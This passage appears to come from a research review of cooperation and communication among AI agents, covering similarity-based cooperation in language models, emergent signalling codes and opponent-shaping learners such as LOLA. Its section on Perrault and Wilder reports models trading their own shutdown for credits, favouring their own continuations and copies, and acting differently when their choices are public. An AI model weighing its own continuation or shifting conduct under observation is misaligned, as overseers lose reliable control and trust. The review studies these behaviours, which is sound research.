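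Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on its starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in this game because tit-for-tat is easier to write than a cooperative strategy for moving around a grid.

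### Strategies written in plain English

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, dispensed with code. Players submit their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model decides what each strategy requires. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The recipient has no move, but the dictator's choice can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Nine strategies each played dictator to all nine, including a copy of themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions:

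| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Takes from | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | Selfish | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators that are not too generous | All except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat Generous | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
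| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
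| Generous | Always share | Nobody | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everybody | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

Receiving v units is scored as ln(1 + v), so each additional unit adds less to a player's score. The dictator scores ln 61, or 4.11, by taking all 60 units, while sharing them equally gives each player ln 31, or 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.677 and raises the recipient's by 3.434. The gain is about 5.07 times the loss, so a player who receives a share once makes up for having shared five times.

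First place was close enough that the winner depended on that rate. Mirror shared with five more strategies than the coalition did, which lowered its score by 5 × 0.677 = 3.384. In return it received one more share, from Chivalry, which added 3.434, so Mirror won by 0.050.

Conditional sharers did well because most other strategies rewarded them. Selfish kept all 60 units whenever it was the dictator, but only Generous shared with it. Generous shared with all nine strategies and received shares from five.

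The ranking depends on diminishing returns. If every unit were worth the same, each share would take 30 from the dictator and give 30 to the recipient, an exchange rate of 1. With the same 81 decisions, the coalition would then rank first and Selfish would rise from last place to third. The ranking also depends on the entrants, seven of which share conditionally. Glass points out that universal taking is still a Nash equilibrium.

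### When cooperators punish each other

Generous creates a problem for the other cooperators because it rewards strategies that take. The coalition responds by taking from Generous and from other strategies that are too lenient by its rule. Chivalry instead takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The coalition and Chivalry both share with ordinary cooperators and punish Selfish, but they take from each other because the coalition punishes sharing with Generous and Chivalry punishes taking from it.

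Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. Of 2,000 random starting mixes, 79.6% led to a population divided equally among Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, with Generous almost extinct. The other 20.4% led to a population of 30% Mirror, 19% Chivalry, and about 17% each of Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability. The dispute determined which cooperators survived, but nearly everybody shared in both outcomes, and total welfare differed by only 0.3%.

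The exchange rate also explains why Generous can survive. In a population split equally among the second group's five strategies, a coalition player would gain 4 × 0.677 = 2.71 by taking from four of them but lose Chivalry's share, worth 3.43, and so end up worse off than the others. Protecting Generous therefore works only if the exchange rate is above 4, which requires an endowment above about 25.6 units.

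Other models mostly interpreted the strategies in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78. All the disagreements were in borderline cases. Even so, the texts do not settle every decision. When two Mirrors meet, each should share if the other would, so mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. FairBot avoids this circularity through Löb's theorem, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids it by sometimes cooperating without checking.

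While working out how Universalizability would treat Mirror, Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide what two Mirrors do when they meet. It wrote that when two "tit-for-tat" or reciprocal strategies meet, "they cooperate", and chose sharing. Glass defends this as what whoever wrote such a strategy probably intended, but the model still filled a gap in the rule with a familiar idea about reciprocity. If two Mirrors took from each other instead, Mirror would lose 2.757 points and first place.

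### Cooperation by similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models received a similarity score instead of the other agent's strategy. The prompt for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma stated that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", meaning similar in how the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. It also stated that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that both had the same information. The researchers varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each score.

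Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from full defection to full cooperation as the score rose, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at a score of 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout, and its cooperation rose only slowly.

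In many of their written explanations, the models treat the score, s, as the chance that the other player will follow the same reasoning to the same choice, and assume that it otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. The threshold stays the same if the other player sometimes cooperates for its own reasons, because that adds the same amount to both options. The earlier calculation for copies gave a threshold of three quarters because it used the total probability of matching choices, including matches unrelated to similar reasoning.

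High similarity can also lead a model to defect. In some of its answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that an identical player would see this too. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way at 100% similarity. Both models accepted that the choices would match, but did not treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's.

### Are the models reasoning or repeating what they have read?

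Models may cooperate with similar players because they reason that their decisions are correlated, or because they repeat norms from their training text, such as that reciprocity is good and that similar people should help each other. These explanations overlap because the argument from correlation has also been published. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in 1985. A model could have learned the argument from a book and still apply it correctly to a new case.

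Changing the payoffs gives the best evidence that some models do apply it. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and for a lone defector from 3 to 6, the calculated threshold fell from 50% to 20%. With rewards of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores, and nearly always cooperated once the score reached a point between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models' behavior changed little when the researchers did this. A general preference for helping similar players would not predict this pattern so closely. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched more sharply near 50%.

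A general norm of cooperation cannot explain the results either, since all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. In their written reasoning, they nearly always cited their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

But several models also responded to similarity scores that carried no information about how either agent decides. In one control, the prompt described a score based on random die rolls or coin tosses assigned to the two agents. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The word "similar" seems to have influenced these models even without evidence that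 the agents were alike.

Another control restated each similarity score as a difference, so "80% similar" became "20% different". A model that calculated from the score alone should have answered the same way under both wordings. Gemini did, but Gemma now cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. The evidence therefore suggests that several models can calculate what a correlation implies but are poor at checking whether there is one.

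That weakness also affects scores based on real behaviour. The researchers first scored similarity by how often pairs of models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The scores were low, and the models almost always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

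### Continuations, forks and other models

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested whether models are generous even when the other model makes no decision that could correlate with theirs. Their prompts described a platform on which each model earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for computing. A model whose balance fell below zero would be shut down. The tested model chose how to divide credits or tasks between itself and another model, which would never see the question or the answer.

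In one version, the other model was described as a "continuation" of the tested model, with a copy of everything in its context. In another, it was called a "fork", and the rest of the description was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this gave its continuation an extra 10,000 credits, but almost never for a fork. Both descriptions gave the same information about how the other model would behave, so reasoning about its behaviour cannot explain the difference. Perrault and Wilder take the difference as a sign that Sol valued the other model's welfare more when the relationship sounded closer.

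Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone. It valued credits for others as highly as its own and accepted shutdown to keep another model running. The main exception was a model described as spending its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the platform shut that model down. Fable's choices generally changed little when it was told that future partners would see them. Sol and GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, gave away more credits and more of the tasks they preferred when their choices were public, which suggests that reputation partly influenced them.

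A third setting tested reasoning about copies more directly. The prompt told the model that it was in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does could raise this average by cooperating with them. Sol and GLM instead became less cooperative and mostly took credits for themselves. Only Fable favoured its own continuation and fork over other models, as Perrault and Wilder expected a model reasoning about predictable copies to do. Fable also became more willing to let a copy be shut down for credits, so it was not simply being kinder to copies.

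The models' explanations are an imperfect guide to these motives. Sol's behaviour changed in several settings where the summaries of its reasoning barely mentioned the corresponding motive, although GLM's full reasoning usually did. The superrational arguments in the similarity experiment are therefore weaker evidence than the shifts in cooperation as the payoffs changed. Perrault and Wilder also warn that a different framing or role can dramatically change what current models do. None of these experiments varied the training text, so they can show when a model's choices fit the argument from correlation, but not where the model learned that argument.

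## How do learning agents develop signals of their own?

Language models can explain their strategies to each other in English or Python because they learned both from text that people wrote. Agents with no shared language can also learn to communicate, starting from signals that mean nothing to any of them. Researchers call this emergent communication.

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic problem in 1969 as a signalling game. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the north door or the south door. A sender can see where it is, but can only light a red lamp or a green one. A receiver sees the lamp and opens one door. Both get 1 if the receiver finds the prize and 0 if not.

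### Two equally good codes

Each player has four strategies, and the table gives the expected payoff for every combination:

| Sender | Red: open north; green: open south | Red: open south; green: open north | Always open north | Always open south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for north, green for south | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Green for north, red for south | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
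| Always green | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The sender and receiver always find the prize with two of the 16 combinations. These are opposite codes, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. If the sender uses one code and the receiver the other, they never find the prize, so they would do better if the receiver ignored the lamp.

Both perfect codes are Nash equilibria, but so are four combinations in which nobody communicates. If the sender always lights red and the receiver always opens north, the sender gains nothing by changing because the receiver ignores the lamp, and the receiver gains nothing by changing because the lamp carries no information. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni point out in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) that learning agents might settle on a precise language, a vague one or no language, or might never settle.

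A very simple kind of learning can still produce a code. Give the sender an urn for each door, holding one red ball and one green. Give the receiver an urn for each colour of lamp, holding one ball marked north and one marked south. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what it sees, does what the ball indicates and puts it back. After a success, both players add another ball of the kind they drew. After a failure they change nothing. The first rounds might go like this:

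1. The prize is behind the north door. The sender draws red, the receiver draws north, and they succeed. The sender's north urn now has two red balls and one green, and the receiver's red urn has two north balls and one south.
2. The prize is behind the south door. The sender draws red and the receiver draws north, so they fail.
3. The prize is behind the south door again. The sender draws green, the receiver draws south, and they succeed. Both add a ball.

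After the first round, green was already the better signal for south, though no one had used it yet, because red would lead the receiver to the south door only a third of the time and green would do so half the time. After the third round, the players' chance of success had risen from one half to 5/9. If each of the two successful pairings had occurred ten times, with no other successes, the chance would be 85%, and after a hundred times each it would be 98%. If the first success had come with green, the opposite code would have gained the early lead.

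### Learning from rewards or from gradients

Neural networks can learn codes in much the same way, but the sender and receiver have to learn at the same time. The sender gets no reward for a useful message until the receiver responds to it, and the receiver cannot learn to respond until the sender uses the message consistently.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two solutions on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can see the switch and flip it, and can announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. The agents get 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if time runs out first.

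In the first method, a network estimates how much reward will follow from each action and each message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates, but 5% of the time it picks at random. Training then moves the estimates towards the rewards that actually followed.

The second method lets agents send any number during training, instead of just "on" or "off". The number feeds directly into the receiver's network, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error. The program passes this information, called a gradient, back to the sender's network and adjusts the weights that produced the message. The sender therefore learns how to improve its message, as well as whether the outcome was good. After training, the agents can send only "on" or "off". The researchers added noise to the numbers during training,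 which pushed the messages towards two well-separated values that could be converted to "on" and "off" without losing their meaning.

With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. In the strategy the researchers examined, a prisoner who entered after the second day could tell from the switch whether one or two prisoners had already been there. With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies. Agents that learned from rewards alone, each with its own network, did no better than agents that could not communicate. The best results came from combining gradients with a single network shared by all the agents, which also meant they did not have to learn the same code separately.

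In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged one bit at a time over four steps and then guessed each other's digit. Agents trained with gradients developed a binary code for the ten digits, but those trained on rewards alone failed.

Foerster and colleagues use a simpler game to explain why rewards can be a poor guide. Two agents each receive a random bit. The first sends a one-bit message, and the second then chooses action 1 or 2. They gain 1 if the two bits and the action add up to an even number, and lose 1 otherwise. While the second agent ignores the message, either message earns an average of 0, so the first agent has no reason to prefer one. The gradient does not average out to zero, because it also depends on what the second agent saw and did. But this method needs a training program with access to both networks, which separate owners would rarely allow.

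### Games about pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues used a referential game, in which a sender has to identify one object among several for a receiver. They drew pairs of photographs from 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. The sender saw both pictures, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the symbol and the two pictures in random order.

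In each training game, the sender's network gave every symbol a probability, and the program drew one using those probabilities. The receiver's network compared that symbol with both pictures and chose between them at random, favouring the better match. If the choice was right, both agents received a reward of 1, and the program adjusted their weights so that they were more likely to repeat their choices. This resembles adding a ball to an urn, except that changing a network's weights also affects how it responds to similar pictures.

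After 50,000 rounds of training, the agents succeeded in 99% to 100% of test games. One sender design used as many as 58 of its 100 symbols, while a more generic design used only two, which corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver only has to decide which picture fits better. Given a symbol for "living", the receiver could pick the more animal-like of two pictures even if neither showed an animal.

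The symbols' meanings partly matched human categories. When the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the 58-symbol sender used most often for each, 46% of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with about 19% expected by chance. The codes did not depend entirely on the details of a particular photograph, since the agents still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when they saw different pictures of the same kinds of object, such as two breeds of dog.

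Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the task harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Their sender saw only the target, and the receiver had to find it among 128 pictures. Messages could contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. To pass gradients between the agents, the program chose one symbol at each step but calculated the gradient as if the sender had sent a weighted mixture of symbols. The best-known version of this code succeeded 95.65% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Learning from rewards alone usually took about five times as many updates, although it worked better when messages had only one symbol.

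In the messages that Havrylov and Titov inspected, a symbol's meaning depended on its position. Symbol 5747 indicated an animal in first place but had no obvious meaning in third place. The sequence 5747, 5747, 7125 indicated a particular type of bear. Each further symbol seemed to narrow the meaning of the one before it.

### Why are invented messages often so long?

Human languages tend to give common words short forms. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural networks do the same. A speaker network had to identify 1,000 different inputs, the most common of which appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Each message could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40.

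The networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. The networks' messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each input appeared. English words average 3.7 letters, and the most efficient possible code would have averaged 2.3 symbols.

Trained speaker networks send long messages partly because doing so takes them no extra effort, whereas people have to work to produce each sound. Long messages are also easier for the listener to tell apart. When Chaabouni and colleagues fed messages to untrained listeners, the trained speakers' long messages produced internal states that were further apart than those produced by shorter codes. Untrained speakers showed no such preference for length. Most of the length seems to be repetition, since the trained speakers tended to send the same symbol over and over.

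A small penalty for every symbol cut the average message length to 7.2 symbols and led the networks to use the shortest messages for the most common inputs. It also made learning slower and less reliable, and in some settings a larger penalty prevented the networks from learning to communicate.

### When do messages have meaningful parts?

"Red square" is compositional because its meaning comes from the meanings of "red" and "square" and how they combine. Someone who knows "red square" and "blue circle" can understand "red circle" without having heard it before. If every object had its own arbitrary name, they would have to learn the name for a red circle separately.

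Agents often invent codes of the second kind, as Kottur, Moura and colleagues found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). They used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, by exchanging symbols over two rounds with another agent that could see the object. The agents reached 100% accuracy on the objects they had trained with under all three sets of rules, but did very differently on new combinations:

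| Symbols for questioner and answerer | Answerer remembers the first round | Code that developed | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Yes | Pairs of symbols assigned to whole objects | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | Symbols that change meaning between questions and rounds | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 | No | Fixed symbols for each attribute and its values | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer could name the whole object and mostly ignore the question. Twelve symbols were enough to give every colour, style and shape its own name, but the agents still developed a more complicated code. An answerer with no memory cannot tell the first round from the second, so it has to use symbols the same way in both. With this answerer, the questioner learned to send Y to ask about shape and X to ask about colour. For a red square, the answers were 2 and 4.

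A later experiment suggests that the small number of objects was part of the problem. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, gave agents up to thousands of combinations of attributes and held back 10% of them for testing. The more combinations there were, the better the agents communicated about new ones. With enough combinations, accuracy was nearly perfect, even without a limit on the agents' memory.

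These codes were often not compositional. One of the paper's measures scores how closely each position in a message refers to a single attribute. For each position, it takes the symbol's information about the attribute it reveals most about, subtracts its information about the attribute it reveals second most about, and divides by the total information in that position. The average over all positions is 1 for a code that separates attributes perfectly. In one set of runs, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with any of three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 experimental settings.

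One of the more orderly codes used three symbols to describe two attributes, each with 100 possible values. When the researchers scrambled everything except the third symbol, the listener still identified the first attribute 89% of the time. With only the second symbol intact, it identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguity in the other two.

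### Why partners trained apart may not understand each other

Suppose two pairs of agents separately learn the game with the doors, and each pair is equally likely to settle on either of the two perfect codes. If a sender from one pair then plays with a receiver from the other, there is an even chance that they use the same code and always succeed. Otherwise, they always fail. On average they do no better than guessing, although each did perfectly with its original partner.

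Adding more signals does not help a sender and receiver from different pairs understand each other. With ten states and ten signals, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 perfect codes. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, they will match on an average of one state in ten, again no better than guessing. Real networks may share biases that make some codes more likely, such as the preference for long messages, but these would not normally fix the meaning of every symbol.

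A new partner can learn an existing code, and may learn it more easily if the code is compositional. In the 2020 experiments, Chaabouni and colleagues kept trained senders fixed and trained new receivers to understand them. Receivers learned faster when the symbols in each position referred to a single attribute. The correlation between this property and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for a different type of network.

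*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) argues that this advantage depends on the task. Its experiments with handwritten codes showed that a non-compositional code can be as quick to learn as a compositional one, or quicker. The receivers in the earlier experiments had to report each attribute separately, which probably favoured codes that also kept attributes separate.

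Another remedy is to connect the code to a language that the new partner already knows. Lazaridou and colleagues had a sender alternate between playing the picture game and learning the usual names of objects. They then showed people two pictures and the name that went with the sender's symbol. People chose the right picture 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, even though most of the pictures contained no object the sender had learned to name. For example, all ten people who saw "dolphin" correctly chose the picture of the sea.

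### Did Facebook shut down bots that invented a language?

Facebook researchers published the finding that two of their chatbots had drifted away from ordinary English. Newspapers later reported, in the summer of 2017, that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a secret language, but the researchers continued the project.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and could not see the other's values, and neither scored anything without an agreement. The researchers first trained a model to imitate these conversations, then had it negotiate with another model and rewarded it for the value of the items it obtained.

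The reward depended only on the deal, so when both models were learning, nothing kept their English intact. One produced lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, a co-author who also worked on the study by Kottur and colleagues, explained that repeating a word five times might mean that a bot wanted five of an item. According to Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, another garbled line meant the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. These readings are plausible, but *Deal or No Deal?* does not analyse the drifted language or test how consistently the bots used it.

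The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept the second model fixed. The learning model then had to stay understandable to a partner that spoke like a person. They also made one update based on the human conversations after every four updates based on rewards. Facebook described the drift and the solution in a blog post in June, weeks before the headlines.

Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". The team had stopped some experiments in which the bots no longer used English as people do, then rewarded the bots for using it correctly. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post that BOOM, another fact-checking site, reported at the time.

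The bots the project produced spoke English well enough that few of the people who negotiated with them seemed to realise they were machines. The strongest version averaged 4.6 points against people's 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, compared with 94% of those with the model that imitated people. According to Facebook's post, the new bots bargained harder and people sometimes walked away, so this gap need not reflect a language problem.

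### Do language models invent codes?

Language-model agents start with a shared language, so they have less need for a new one, though they might still benefit from a shorter one. In a repeated reference game, a speaker describes the same few pictures to the same listener many times. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) notes that human speakers become more efficient over the rounds while their listeners become more accurate. A speaker might shorten "the one that looks like a skater with a leg stuck out" to "the skater".

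Language models do not seem to develop their own signals by default. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents that could process both text and images kept writing full descriptions instead of gradually shortening them. They needed few exchanges to identify a picture but used many words in each. The paper attributes the phrases partners shared to the models' general writing style rather than to anything they had worked out together.

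Training can change this if it penalizes longer messages. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to describe pictures and then tested them with human listeners. Over a series of games with photographs, the models' messages became 41% shorter and communication became 16% more successful. With tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages became 7% longer over the interaction. The small networks with no penalty for length tended much more strongly toward longer messages.

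Agents can also develop a code without weight updates if their context contains a record of it. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a model's prompt lists made-up words such as "watopo" and "pikuku", each paired with a combination of shape, colour and number. The model learns the words from this list and then uses them to play a referential game.

The agents' memory affects the code they develop. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one model with fixed weights played both sender and receiver, using five memory designs. The design changed the code, but the agents usually developed a lookup table, a list that pairs messages with objects. Such a list works for objects already on it but, like the codes that Kottur's agents developed with 64 symbols, is little help with new ones.

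A model can also design a compact language on purpose. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), a language model writes several symbolic languages, each with its own grammar, and reuses them across many problems. Another step chooses which languages to use for a given problem, aiming for the most correct answers within a fixed limit on generated text. The model must read a description of each language before using it, so a longer prompt offsets some of the reduction in generated text.

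## What happens when agents have access to each other's parameters or activations?

Players in a program game read each other's finished decision rules. Agents that are still learning can also use each other's parameters (the numbers that determine a policy, such as a network's weights) to predict how each other's policies are about to change. An agent can then choose its own policy partly to influence what the other learns.

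### Why naive learners end up defecting

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) studies agents with access to each other's parameters in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A naive learner repeatedly adjusts its probabilities in the direction that would most improve its own payoff if the other player's policy stayed the same.

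A simpler version of the game shows why two such learners drift towards defection. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability a, plus an extra r if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, so a measures its unconditional generosity and r its reciprocity. Over a long game, player 1 cooperates in a + rq of the rounds, and the average payoffs are:

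- Player 1: 1 − a + (2 − r)q
- Player 2: 1 + 2a + (2r − 1)q

If both players start by cooperating at random half the time (a = q = ½ and r = 0), player 2 learns to defect because its payoff falls as q rises. Player 1 lowers both a and r because its payoff falls as either rises. Player 2 would gain from cooperating if r were above ½, but player 1 never raises r because it treats q as fixed.

### Taking the other's learning into account

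Foerster and Chen's method, known as LOLA, changes what a learner tries to maximise. Instead of its payoff against the opponent's current policy, it considers its payoff after the opponent has taken one more naive learning step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. Player 2's next step is Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step. If the step is small, player 1's payoff afterwards is approximately:

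V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Player 1 then works out how this quantity changes with its own parameters. The method treats ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed at this point, which gives the direction of learning as:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

A naive learner uses only the term before the plus sign. The term after it multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy by how much player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. Player 1 needs player 2's parameters to calculate this second term.

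In the simpler game, the extra term for reciprocity is η × (2 − r) × 2. At the starting point this is 4η, while the naive part is −½, so player 1 becomes more reciprocal if η is above ⅛. The extra term for generosity is zero because a doesn't affect whether player 2 gains by cooperating. Player 1 therefore gives up unconditional generosity and makes its cooperation depend on player 2's. At the extreme, where a is 0 and r is 1, this strategy is tit-for-tat.

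The full game gave much the same result. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged 1.94 a round and pairs of naive learners 1.02. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive ones. Separate runs compared the learning rules with each other (player 1's payoff first):

| Player 1's learning rule | Player 2 is naive | Player 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
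| Naive | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| LOLA | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Each player does better with LOLA, whichever learning rule the other uses. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA earned only 1.83 against a LOLA learner, so anticipating LOLA brought no gain.

LOLA learners need each other's parameters to discover tit-for-tat, but the policies they learn depend only on the previous round's moves. They can also estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, with somewhat worse results. In the Coin Game, where taking coins of the other player's colour hurts that player, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had the true parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Exact estimates are impossible here because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

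When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It proposes a method that removes this inconsistency. LOLA's extra term can also push learners away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable. *LOQA* (2024) describes a remedy that blends LOLA with a steadier learning rule.

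### Extortion

An agent that can steer another's learning can also exploit it. Suppose player 1 in the simpler game sets a to 0 and r to 0.6. Player 2's payoff is then 1 + 0.2q, so it learns to cooperate in every round and earns 1.2. Player 1 cooperates only 60% of the time and earns 2.4. Player 2 keeps cooperating because defecting would earn it only 1. Player 1 takes seven-eighths of what the two gain over mutual defection, an arrangement game theorists call extortion.

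*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) found that LOLA's cooperation depends on how many of the opponent's learning steps it anticipates. Learners that anticipated a few steps cooperated with each other. Those that anticipated many did badly together because each tried to extort the other. A policy trained with 20 steps of anticipation also extorted a new naive learner trained against it.

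Their explanation is that LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's actual parameters. After a few simulated steps, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which resists extortion. After many steps, it resembles an ordinary naive learner, against which extortion is the best strategy.

### Do agents need the parameters?

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents that never see an opponent's parameters. These agents play many games in a row against the same opponent and remember all of them, so they can observe how a naive opponent's play changes as it learns between games. They are trained to maximise their total reward over the series, so a move that lowers their reward now can raise the total by changing what the opponent does later. Because the opponent learns from a batch of games played in parallel, the method credits each move with the opponent's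 later behaviour across the whole batch.

These learning-aware agents learned different strategies depending on whom they trained with. They learned extortion when they trained only against naive learners. When they trained only against each other, they kept defecting, because they could no longer watch an opponent learn and so never discovered that reciprocity would change its behavior. In a mixed group, they cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, although they were not told which kind of agent they were facing. The naive learners gave them a reason to stop defecting, and trying to extort other learning-aware agents was unprofitable.

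The researchers repeated this in a game where two players collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained using earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time disabling each other.

In later work at Google, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues dropped the series of games (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). Their agents played single games of 100 rounds, half against other learners and half against fixed policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. To do well, an agent had to infer from its opponent's moves what kind of opponent it faced and adapt within the game. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

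Extortion seems to have been a step toward cooperation. The researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, in one version earning about 2.25 a round, more than the 2 available from mutual cooperation. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. With a standard learning algorithm, however, some pairs later fell back into defection.

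In another test, Weis and colleagues gave each agent information about its opponent at the start of the game: the exact probabilities of its moves if it was fixed, or a marker if it was another learner. The agents ended up defecting against each other. Because they no longer had to infer an opponent's policy from its moves, they did not develop the adaptability that had made them responsive to pressure. The test does not contradict the LOLA results, since the agents never saw another learner's parameters. Together with the work of Meulemans and colleagues, it shows that self-interested learners can come to cooperate without parameter access, and that more information about opponents can prevent cooperation. The agents were small networks playing a simple game, but Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large models, which also adapt to what is in their context.

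### Sharing activations within a team

Researchers have mostly studied shared activations among agents with the same goal, which have no reason to exploit what they see.

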